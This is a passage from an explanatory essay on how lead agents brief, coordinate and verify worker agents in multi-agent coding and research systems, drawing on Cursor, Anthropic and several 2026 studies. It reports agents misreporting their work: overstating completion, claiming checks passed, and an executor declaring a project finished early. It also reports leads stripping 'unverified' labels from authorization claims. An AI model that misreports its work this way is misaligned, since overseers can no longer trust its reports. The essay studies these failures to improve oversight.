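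The four-part brief does little to help here, since "find the release year of this song" is a clear objective. It would be safer for the lead to quote the user's request and label anything it has added as a guess.

### Agreeing on what "done" means

An engineer at Anthropic had a similar worry in 2026 when designing a harness that builds whole applications. A planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a builder writes the code, and a reviewer tests it. The planner doesn't manage the other two, but its specification serves as their brief. The engineer told the planner to be ambitious about features but to describe the technical design only in broad terms, because a wrong technical detail in the specification could spread through everything the builder did afterwards.

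The planner turned a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games into a specification of 16 features, to be built over ten rounds of work called sprints. But a high-level specification doesn't define when a feature is finished. A "level editor" could be a screen with a few buttons, or a tool that lets the user draw a level, save it and play it.

The harness therefore had the builder and the reviewer agree on a *sprint contract* before each sprint. The builder proposed what it would build and how to verify that it worked. The reviewer checked whether this was the right thing to build, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The builder then wrote the code, and the reviewer tested it against the contract. The contract for the third sprint contained 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

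This delays the detailed decisions until the builder can look at the code it already has. It also sets the standard before the work is finished, which makes it harder to lower the standard to fit the result. One weakness is that the builder proposes its own test, so the reviewer has to notice if it is too easy.

The resulting game was playable, while the one a single agent made from the same request was not. But the full harness cost over 20 times as much, and it added a planner, contracts and a reviewer at once, so we can't tell how much the contracts contributed.

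When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints because the new model could work coherently without them. The reviewer now checked the whole application after the builder finished. In a music program built this way, the reviewer found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification explicitly required this. The planner's document was apparently enough to define at least that requirement for a finished application. The engineer kept the planner because, when given only the user's short request, the builder started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

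### What Cursor learned about instructions

In Cursor's browser project, which used hundreds of agents, Lin at first told the agents to focus on fixing bugs and implementing specifications, the documents that define how browsers should behave. "Spec implementation" was too vague because it gave the agents no reason to put common features first, and they spent their time on features that few web pages use.

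Lin had also assumed the agents would make the browser reasonably fast, but they didn't balance speed against their other goals until the instructions required it and the harness enforced time limits. The agents also knew they were supposed to build the browser from scratch, but they still used existing software libraries for some parts. Listing the forbidden libraries fixed this in a later run.

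Constraints such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than reminders such as "remember to finish implementations" (a TODO is a programmer's note marking unfinished work). Lin attributes this to models generally doing good work by default, so instructions should mostly set limits. The constraint is also easier to check, because an agent can search its code for TODOs.

Lin is wary of long checklists for broad tasks because agents focus on the listed items and neglect the rest. Anthropic's 27 criteria are compatible with this concern because they covered a single feature, where two agents could probably list most of what mattered. No list would come close to covering what matters in an entire browser.

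Cursor and Anthropic also differ on how much technical detail a planner should provide. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes agents rebuilding the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. Cursor's planners made the design decisions and gave workers detailed, explicit instructions. But the planners received reports from workers and could look at the code as it grew, whereas Anthropic's planner wrote its specification before there was any code. Detailed instructions seem much safer when the planner can check them.

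Detailed briefs may also make cheaper workers good enough. When GPT-5.5 was both planner and worker, the workers cost $9,373. When Opus 4.8 planned for a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, the workers cost $411. Both versions eventually passed the whole test suite. Claude Fable 5 used far fewer planning tokens than Opus when it planned for the same cheap workers, but the workers used several times as many tokens as they had under Opus, and the total cost was higher. Perhaps Fable's briefs left more for the workers to figure out, though Lin doesn't test this.

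Lin wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol for these runs but used GPT-5.5 instead. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed unusually sensitive to literal and emphasised wording, and it went into runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced. Lin had no time to adjust the prompts for such a new model, and adjusting them for only one model would have made the comparison unfair.

Other recent models can also take instructions literally. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, a model reviewing code that is told to "only report high-severity issues" may report fewer issues than the developer wanted. Anthropic recommends asking for every issue and filtering the list afterwards. Opus 5 also checks its own work without prompting, so instructions to verify everything make it check too much.

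*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models. Opus 5 still works best with the complete task specification at the start, but it needs less advice on how to work. A brief full of such advice written for an older model could make a newer one perform worse, which makes delegation harder for a lead whose workers run on a different model.

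### How much of the fault is the human's

Lin blames the human instructions for many of the browser's problems. The first version had an architecture that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin calls a failure of the initial specification. The agents had followed their instructions, and the scale of the project amplified any flaws in those instructions.

I think this puts too little blame on the planners. A human engineer would assume that a browser has to be reasonably fast, even if nobody said so. The human left out that requirement, and Cursor's planners had plenty of opportunities to add it to their workers' briefs, but none of them did.

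Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* also puts much of the burden of clarifying a task on the user. When a prompt leaves something open, Claude acts on its best guess of what the user wants, and longer jobs leave more things open. The guide, written by an engineer, describes Fable as the first model whose work was limited mainly by the engineer's own ability to clarify these points. This is one experienced user's impression, and it concerns a person instructing Claude directly. When a lead agent briefs a worker, information can also be lost at that step.

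The experiments help separate the two kinds of fault. In Sun and colleagues' test, the model had all the information and an explicit rule for dividing it, so most of the mistakes were its own. Fault is harder to assign in the book test. The word "books" in the user's request would probably have prevented the mix-up with the song. But GPT-5 got 91% of the same ambiguous questions right when it worked alone, so the user's omission was usually harmless until the lead had to write a brief.

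Developers share the responsibility, because they write the lead's standing instructions. Anthropic dealt with the semiconductor problem by changing those instructions, so users didn't have to write better questions. A lead can also ask the user what they mean. Anthropic suggests instructing Opus 5 to check in only when different readings of a request "would lead to materially different work". A request to research "the semiconductor shortage" would probably qualify, and asking one question before the workers start takes much less work than having three workers investigate the wrong shortage.

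## Workers that repeat or undo each other's work

In the semiconductor example, two workers researched the same supply chains, which wasted tokens but did little other harm. Overlap does more damage in programming because workers also change files. If two of them edit the same code, the last to finish can erase the other's work. If they build the same component separately, the program ends up with two versions that may behave differently.

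Programmers handle this with version control software, usually Git. Each person or agent edits a private copy of the code and sends changes to the shared version in batches called *commits*. When two commits change the same lines differently, they cause a *merge conflict*, and someone has to decide what the combined code should be.

### Equal agents and one shared file

Cursor's first multi-agent design for its browser project had no lead. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes equal agents that coordinated through a single file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the harness made each agent acquire a lock before changing the file and release it afterwards.

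Agents held the lock for too long or never released it. Some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without acquiring it. Even when locking worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and 20 of them did about as much work as one to three would, a problem that more prompting didn't fix.

Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, in which any agent can read the file at any time, but the harness rejects an update if the file has changed since the agent last read it. If two agents try to claim the same free task, the first succeeds, and the second fails and has to read the file again. The new scheme removed most of the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard tasks. They made small, safe changes that were unlikely to conflict with other agents' work, and no agent took on a large feature from start to finish. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy.

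### From one executor to a tree of planners

The next design had four roles. A planner wrote out the whole approach, an executor managed the work, workers did the tasks the executor gave them, and a judge decided after each round whether another was necessary. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. Because the planner planned everything in advance, agents that went in a bad direction often kept going until the next round.

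Cursor removed the separate planner so that the executor could change its plans at any time without waiting for every worker. It also removed the judge. Lin lists nine jobs that the executor then had, from research to merging code. The overloaded executor planned too few tasks, paused at random, merged workers' changes badly and declared the project finished when it wasn't.

The final design replaced the executor with a tree of planners and isolated the workers from each other. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. Workers therefore can't tell when they are duplicating each other's work, so avoiding overlap depends on how well the planners divide the project.

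The agents building the FastRender browser seem to have divided the work fairly well. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, shows a group in which nine planners had 111 tasks in progress on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Separate planners handled reading stylesheets, matching style rules to parts of a page, and custom properties. The project ran about 2,000 agents at its peak, and Lin told Willison that most commits had no merge conflicts.

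Some duplication was deliberate. One agent needed the JavaScript engine that other agents were still writing, so it added an existing one, QuickJS, apparently planning to remove it once theirs was ready.

### Removing the integrator and tolerating errors

Cursor originally had an *integrator*, an agent that checked the quality of all the workers' changes and merged them into the shared code. Cursor wanted one agent to see the whole project, and it wanted to keep hundreds of workers from merging at once. But all work then had to pass through the integrator. The browser system peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour, and at that rate an integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each one. Cursor tried changing the integrator's prompt, then removed the integrator and let workers resolve conflicts themselves.

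Requiring every commit to be free of errors caused a similar delay. A single typo in the shared code could stop the whole system, because many agents ran into it, left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's fixes. Cursor therefore allowed small errors in commits, assuming that some agent would soon fix them. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant, and suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it before release.

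Even a constant error rate can leave a program broken most of the time. Suppose agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 2% of them introduce an error that stops the program from compiling, and each error lasts six minutes. That makes 20 new errors an hour, so the code contains an average of $20 \times 0.1 = 2$ errors at any moment. If errors arrive at random, the program compiles only $e^{-2} \approx 14\%$ of the time.

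The code that Cursor published in January was in roughly this state. A developer writing as embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, checked the last 100 commits and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly. This shows that Cursor announced the project without publishing a repaired snapshot, though the browser may have compiled earlier, since 100 commits would cover only six minutes at the system's peak rate. A few days later Cursor added build instructions, and Willison, in *16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”*, reported that they produced a working browser that displayed pages legibly, with obvious glitches.

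The critic then built a simpler browser with a single agent. According to *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026), this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, while Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines. The browsers differ in scope, so the gap doesn't measure how much of Cursor's code was waste, but it is a good reason not to treat lines of code or numbers of commits as evidence of progress.

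### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor's SQLite experiment from July 2026 is a more informative test. Cursor ran the old and redesigned versions of its harness on the same job. The agents had to write SQLite in Rust from its manual alone, without access to the source code, the tests, the program itself or the internet.

Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know the suite existed, so they could not write code just to pass it. Cursor also reviewed the code and the runs for shortcuts.

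Both harnesses ran with four combinations of models and the same time budget. GPT-5.5 was both planner and worker in one combination, and Grok 4.5 was both in another. In the other two, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. After four hours, the new harness scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one between 11% and 77%. All four runs with the new harness later reached 100%. The four-hour scores are a rough measure, since some agents built broad foundations first and scored low until late in the run.

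Lin gives the most detail on the two Grok 4.5 runs:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages (major components) | 54 | 9 |

The old run produced about 70 times as many commits and got much less done. Its conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor paused it just under two hours in. In the most contested file, 1,173 different agents had made changes.

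Most of the fall in conflicts came with a fall in commits. The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its early pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours, or at most half a conflict per commit. That is an improvement, but far less than 70-fold. The two declines are hard to separate because agents that keep overwriting each other produce more of both commits and conflicts.

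These are also probably the most dramatic figures available. The old Grok run is the only one Cursor had to pause, and Lin doesn't give conflict counts for the other combinations. The contrast with the browser, where most commits supposedly had no conflicts, may be partly due to the task, because a browser has many parts that agents can build separately, while the parts of a database are more closely connected.

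Code size fell in other combinations too. With Fable 5 planning, both harnesses eventually passed the whole suite, but the engine was 64,305 lines under the old harness and 9,908 under the new one. With Opus 4.8 planning, the old harness reached 97% with 19,013 lines and the new one reached 100% with 4,645. Smaller code that passes the same tests is good evidence that the agents duplicated less work, although the suite only checks whether queries return the right answers, not how fast they run or whether data survives a crash.

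The cost of a run depended mainly on which models it used. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports $1,339 for Opus 4.8 with Composer 2.5, $1,928 for Grok 4.5, $2,234 for Fable 5 with Composer 2.5 and $10,565 for GPT-5.5. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 ($5,153) and Fable 5 ($20,057) without a cheaper model, but graded those runs only informally. Cursor has a commercial interest in this comparison because Composer is its own model and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, had recently bought Cursor.

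### Split-brain design and its fixes

The old Grok run produced three separate SQL packages. Lin calls this kind of duplication *split-brain design*, in which two planners, unaware of each other, build the same thing differently in separate parts of the code. Suppose one planner handles sorting rows and another handles filtering them. Both need a rule for whether the number 10 comes before the text "9". If each writes its own rule, the database may sort by one order and filter by another. Git won't report a conflict because the two rules are in different files.

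Cursor dealt with this by changing the planners' instructions. A planner must now make design decisions itself and ensure that no two branches it delegates have to settle the same question. In the sorting example, the planner above both branches would choose the rule and include it in both briefs. The detailed briefs that Cursor prefers therefore serve a second purpose, since workers may each decide differently on anything the planner leaves open.

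Sometimes two planners know about each other but still disagree, and each keeps reversing the other's changes. To handle this, agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Any code that relies on a decision includes a reference to the document, and the compiler checks that the reference is valid. If two planners record contradictory decisions, another agent merges the documents, and the result reaches the dependent code through the references.

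A neutral agent resolves ordinary merge conflicts on behalf of both sides. Lin wrote in January that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July had found them bad at it, because a worker usually either overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned its own. The neutral agent restores part of the integrator's job, but it acts only when two changes conflict, so other work doesn't have to wait for it.

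When many agents add to the same file, it grows until almost every change causes a conflict. Workers can now flag such a file, and the harness then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up. Agents also tended to leave central code alone even when it needed changing, perhaps because they had learned to be careful in human projects. Cursor now lets an agent break other code on purpose if it explains why in a comment. Agents whose code stops compiling find the comment and update their own code to fit the change.

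Cursor made all these changes at the same time as it added a new version control system, a folder of shared notes that every agent reads at the start, and more review of finished work. The new harness did better than the old one with all four combinations of models, which is good evidence that it is an improvement. But the experiment doesn't show which changes mattered, and Lin suspects that review contributed a lot to the quality. To find out, Cursor would have to remove one change at a time and repeat each run, which would be expensive.

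### A C compiler built without a lead

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had more success with equal agents in an experiment published in February 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C, with no lead and no way to message each other. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and whenever one finished a task, the harness started a new session that chose the next one.

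An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent its own changes to the shared version and removed its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that Claude could resolve them.

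These locks probably worked better than Cursor's because each covered only one task. Cursor's agents all needed the same lock to update a shared file, so one slow agent could delay all the others. In Carlini's system, an agent that held a lock for hours only kept the others away from that task.

The work also divided easily at first, because the early compiler failed many separate tests and each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program with it.

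This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling the kernel is one giant task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, and running sixteen agents was no more useful than running one.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to split up the agents' work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the test could move some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents with different shares of the files found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

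The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, although it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, notes that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

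Carlini's agents still duplicated work, often rewriting functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Near the end, new features also kept breaking old ones, so Carlini made the automatic checks stricter. Cursor had instead relaxed its checks, but it had hundreds of agents waiting on the same code, compared with Carlini's 16.

The compiler project therefore gives only limited support for working without a lead. The agents had no lead, but Carlini did much of what a lead would do, including noticing that they were all stuck on one bug and finding a way to split the problem. His solution also needed a finished compiler to compare against, which most new software projects don't have.

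Locks caused more trouble in a smaller project, in which the developer kiankyars (2026) had six agents, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build a simple database modelled on SQLite. Of the 154 commits, 84 only claimed tasks, released them or cleared up old claims. Even so, kiankyars considers duplication the largest problem with parallel agents. Clear boundaries between the database's components and frequent tests helped most.

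Locks stop two agents from doing a task at the same time, but a second agent can still repeat the task once the first releases the lock. Sarkar (2026) simulated this in *Before the Pull Request* with 32 simple scripted agents choosing from a shared pool of tasks. Without coordination, 78% of completed work repeated an already finished task. With locks the figure was 64%, and with locks plus a shared record of finished tasks it was zero. The zero is unsurprising because the scripted agents always obeyed the record, and real agents might not. But the simulation helps explain why Carlini's agents did well while they had tests to fix, since a passing test is a record that the task is finished.

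### Controlled tests of parallel work

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, independent researchers Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) have since tested some of these ideas under controlled conditions. They gave agents 155 pairs of programming requests. The first request in each pair comes from an existing benchmark. The researchers wrote the second by hand for 27 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated it for the other 128. In a contradictory pair, both requests change the same code, and merging two separate solutions fails. For example, one user wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of descending order. One line of code can do both, but two agents working separately may each replace that line with their own version. In a complementary pair, two new parts have to fit together, such as a function that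 returns data and another that uses it.

The table shows how often the final program satisfied both requests. Opus 4.8 ran on 85 of the 155 pairs. The other columns average six setups that used cheaper open models and ran on all the pairs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory, Opus 4.8 | Complementary, Opus 4.8 | Contradictory, open models | Complementary, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
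| A lead gives each request to a worker | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two agents in parallel, with messages and checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |

The lead wrote no code, but it saw both requests before its workers started. With Opus 4.8, this recovered most of what parallel work had lost on contradictory pairs, at 1.58 times the cost of a single agent. This result supports Cursor's decision to have one planner settle any question that affects two workers. The open models gained less on complementary pairs, where the lead scored only six points above two agents working blind.

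Having each parallel agent pass its own tests was not enough to make the combined program work. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the tests for its own request, the combined program satisfied both requests in only 38% of contradictory pairs, compared with 98% for a single agent given both sets of tests. For Opus 4.8, merging with a model trained to resolve conflicts instead of Git raised the success rate only from 14% to 16%. This is a weak test of Cursor's neutral agent, however, because the merging model was small and its developers had trained it to resolve trivial conflicts.

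When agents worked in turn on contradictory pairs, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of handoffs. Showing the second agent the history of earlier edits made the overwriting worse. Agents often compared those edits with their own request, treated them as failed attempts and replaced them, whereas agents without the history sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

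Messages between workers help less than one might expect. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) found that pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both parts. Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise success. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still never discuss what values the code should use. These models are now old, but the newer results for Opus 4.8 have the same pattern.

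Khatua and colleagues also found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, on a small set of 46 tasks. If each extra agent brought its own feature, success would fall somewhat anyway because more features have to work. If the features also failed independently, the two-agent result would imply that each one works about 83% of the time, which would give 57% success with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, so coordination probably did get harder.

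Changes that merge without conflicts can also fail when combined. *CooperBench* includes such cases, and *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) reproduces them deliberately with 12 helper functions from the web framework Django. In these tasks, the changes interfered with each other in 97% of the combinations, and an ideal message about the other agent's change recovered 82%. The tasks were designed to produce interference, so these rates don't measure how common it is in real projects.

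In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial tools Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without workers. They read all 1,062 runs with workers enabled and found 804 coordination failures. The largest group, a third of the total, involved shared files and merging. In Codex, 63% of the failures came from agents writing to the same or related files at once. In one Claude Code run, two workers each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, so one of them unknowingly continued with the other's test data. Giving each worker a private copy of the code, as Cursor's and Carlini's systems do, would not have prevented this unless each worker also had its own temporary folder.

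Using workers took 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens as using a single agent, and increased average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and benchmark. The best results came from the largest projects and from tasks with clearly separate parts. In one such task, eight Kimi Code workers handled supporting files and checks while the lead wrote the core algorithm, which cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds.

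Duplicated effort can be harder to see than a conflict. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which two of four workers had different tasks and different files in the same part of a program. Both had to read much of the same code and learn the same conventions before starting, though neither repeated the other's changes. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, now tells the lead to consider merging tasks that share files or conventions before it starts five or more workers. Garg also forbade Git commands that affect the whole project while several agents are working, after one worker temporarily set aside all uncommitted changes while the others were still writing.

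## What workers report back and what the lead can know

The lead usually sees only a worker's report, so it can miss mistakes that the worker's searches and error messages would reveal. Suppose a worker has to list a company's board members. It finds nine names on a page from 2023, gets an error when it tries the company's current site, and returns the nine names. The lead has no reason to doubt this report, because a worker that had read the current site could have sent one that looked the same.

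### Three ways to report

In the design that Anthropic's 2025 post describes, the lead could not step in while its workers were running. If a worker misread its brief early on, the lead could not find out unless the mistake showed in the worker's report.

At the end of the same post, Anthropic recommends a second arrangement, which it finds suits structured output such as code, reports and charts. Workers save their results to files or another external store and send the lead a short reference. This avoids what Anthropic calls a "game of telephone", in which each retelling loses something. If a worker puts a table of 400 board members in its report, the lead has to read the table and write it out again, which uses tokens twice and risks dropping a row. If the worker saves the table, the user can get the worker's own version. The drawback is that the lead can pass on a file without ever opening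 it.

Cursor's workers send a fuller report. According to Lin, it covers what the worker did and any deviations from the task, along with notes, concerns, findings and feedback. A worker that has finished the code for drawing tables on web pages might add that the code for measuring text gives wrong widths, and the planner can turn that into a new task. The harness delivers each report as a new message, even to a planner that considers its job done, and the planner can then fetch the latest code and plan again. Since workers can't talk to each other, these notes are their main way to pass on a problem outside their own task. Lin doesn't measure how often the notes were accurate or planners acted on them.

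A more recent design, *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), combines several of these ideas. The lead takes reports as they arrive and can start follow-up work while other workers are still running. When the lead finishes, it passes on a summary with references to the evidence and says whether it resolved the question. If it runs out of time, it lists the remaining gaps.

### When a worker's mistake becomes the final answer

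In the MS-Eval benchmark, each model did every task both alone and as a lead, which gives some idea of how often a bad report does damage. In 124 pairs of runs, the model succeeded alone but failed as a lead. Ding and colleagues attribute more than half of these failures to a worker's failed, corrupted or unchecked output passing through to the result, including 14 of Claude Sonnet 5's 22 and the 33 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 45 mentioned earlier.

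One of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures came on a task about the workload of teaching assistants:

1. The lead gave the job of reading the course data to a worker specialised in data analysis.
2. This worker took only a few steps and returned a compressed summary that left out information the task needed.
3. Other workers used the summary to write a spreadsheet, a Notion page and an email. None of them checked it against the course data.
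4. The run failed after 41 critical steps. Working alone, GPT-5.6-Sol had solved the task in 21.

The three later workers could not have noticed the problem by comparing their results, because all three had started from the same summary.

The instructions probably contributed. They told workers to return concise findings, and they told the lead to trust any output that satisfied its "return contract", meaning the kind of result the lead had asked for. A summary can have the right form and still be wrong. But all eight models had these instructions, and some did much better than others. GPT-5.6-Sol delegated on 154 tasks, so failures of this kind affected 21% of them. For Sonnet 5 the figure is 18% of 77 tasks, which suggests that GPT-5.6-Sol had more of these failures mainly because it delegated more. Qwen3.8-Max delegated on 121 tasks and lost only 3 that it had solved alone, for any reason.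 (A model that solves fewer tasks alone also has fewer to lose, so these rates are only a rough comparison.)

In 130 pairs of runs, the lead succeeded where the single agent had failed, though in many of these the lead had started no workers. Qwen3.8-Max had 20 of these successes, seven of which came from workers that checked and repaired the output.

In the annotators' ideal plans, workers return reports that are easier to check. In the survey of five research papers, each reading worker returns the paper's identifier, the source of its facts, the number of sections, and a note of anything missing or contradictory. The lead then confirms that each identifier appears exactly once and calculates the statistics itself. It gives both writing workers the same data and compares their files at the end. Such plans don't guarantee a better result, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded about as often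 alone as when it followed them.

### Claims that the work is done

A worker's most important claim is often that it has finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 contained three or more. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, and the reports mostly went to people. A lead agent faces the same problem but is less likely to notice it, because a person can at least try the program.

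Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated how much the agent had achieved. Outright invention was not the usual problem, since most of these agents had done real work and then claimed too much for it:

- One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong place, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed.
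- Another ran a code checker and kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It reported "All clean", but this line shows only that the check ran. A later check found a formatting error.
- A third tested a plugin with a simulated client and told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

A lead would need to look at the pull request itself to notice the first error, see the checker's full output to notice the second, and know that the client was simulated to notice the third. Asking the worker whether it is sure would not provide this information. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of completion name the exact version of the work, the test conditions, the record that supports the claim, and whatever remains unchecked. The third agent could have written that the plugin started with a simulated client and that nobody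 had yet tried it with the real one.

A model can find many of these claims when it has the full record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the agents' earlier steps and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A version that used the researchers' list of common errors caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same researchers wrote the list and labelled the test reports, which may have inflated the second version's scores. Both versions had access to the agents' earlier steps, which a lead normally doesn't see.

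Checking the state of the work is not always enough either. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes 56 trials in which agents used a service to place data at a target by a deadline. The service failed to meet the terms in 23 trials. The agents accepted 21 of these as complete, even though in 20 of them the agent had read the state back at least once before reporting. Some agents had seen only that the service had accepted the job, or that the data arrived after the deadline. A judge that read the transcripts accepted none of the 23 failures, but it also did not approve 20 of the 33 successes.

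### How a claim loses its "unverified" label

A properly cautious worker's report can still mislead the final reader if the lead leaves out its caveats. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent delegated the question of why an audio player was silent. The worker replied that one component might not be receiving sound. In the final report, the agent stated as fact that this component carried no audio and caused the silence, although nothing in the record had isolated it as the cause.

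Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this is a general weakness of handoffs. An agent may be almost evenly divided between two answers, but it has to pass on one, and the next agent receives the same text as if the first had been certain. In their small experiments, adding a signal of uncertainty made the receiving models less overconfident. The researchers doubt that a single confidence score is enough, because the lead can't tell from a score of 60% whether to repeat a search, ask the user or try another tool.

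Losing the label that marks a claim as unverified can be dangerous when the claim concerns permission. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied notes in which one agent claimed that an action was authorized and a label marked the claim as unverified. Ordinary summarizing and compression often removed the label but kept the claim. Models deciding whether to approve the action then approved risky actions far more often. Sometimes the label survived but moved to the end of the note, away from the claim, which also weakened its effect. Hu wrote the main test cases by hand and used mostly small open models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current products.

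*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes similar losses in constructed handoffs. A summary could turn an instruction to stop into a caveat, or make a disagreement look like consensus. Nothing was lost in these tests when the original restriction was passed on directly, as a separate item that no agent rewrote.

However, agents don't often invent permissions. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) examined the summaries that agents write for their successors when their context windows fill up. In synthetic tasks, two open models added an unsupported permission in at most about 1% of summaries and an unsupported restriction in 1% to 2%. The greater risk seems to be that a summary keeps a claim but leaves out the doubt about it.

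### Agreement that rests on one source

A lead that can't check a report may look for other workers who reached the same conclusion. This helps only if they had different evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of three analysts who all predict that a company will default on its debts. If one has read the accounts, another has seen payment data from the company's banks and the third has interviewed its suppliers, their agreement is informative. If all three rely on the same credit-rating report, they have only one piece of evidence between them.

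In the notation used earlier for the data processing inequality, let $X$ be the answer and $R$ the reports the lead already has. A further report $Z$ is redundant if

$$I(X;Z\mid R)=0,$$

meaning that it reveals nothing about the answer beyond what $R$ already reveals. Bara proves that a lead can't generally detect this from the text. Two workers may describe one source in quite different words, while two independent sources may lead to nearly identical reports.

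Bara tested the consequences with a small language model and synthetic memos about fictional companies' revenue. A formula that treated every report as independent produced a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Repeated readings had made the range much narrower without making the estimate much more accurate. The problem disappeared when each report came from a different memo.

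A simple calculation shows how this affects voting. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, supposes that nine workers each answer a yes-or-no question and are wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 1.96% of the time. Now suppose that in one case out of ten they share a misleading source, which makes each of them wrong 80% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 98.04% of those cases, so its overall error rate is

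$$0.9\times1.96\%+0.1\times98.04\%\approx11.6\%.$$

Checking only the close votes works well in the example above, but not if the bad source is more persuasive. If the source makes each worker wrong 90% of the time, a unanimous verdict is wrong 24% of the time, and checking close votes does slightly worse than checking the same number of cases at random. A lead with a limited number of checks then does best to start with the unanimous verdicts. These results are exact, but they are about simulated votes, and a lead would have to know how often its workers share a bad source to choose which verdicts to check first.

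Giving a judge the original material may not solve the problem. In an experiment from *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed of evidence came to accept a rumour. More often than not, the rumour survived both a majority vote and review by a judge that could see the original material. The paper suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself.

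### Short reports and evidence that can be checked

All of these remedies give the lead more to read. In the earlier example of five workers, the lead read 10,000 tokens of reports instead of 750,000 tokens of web pages. If it read all those pages to check the workers, it would lose most of the benefit of delegating.

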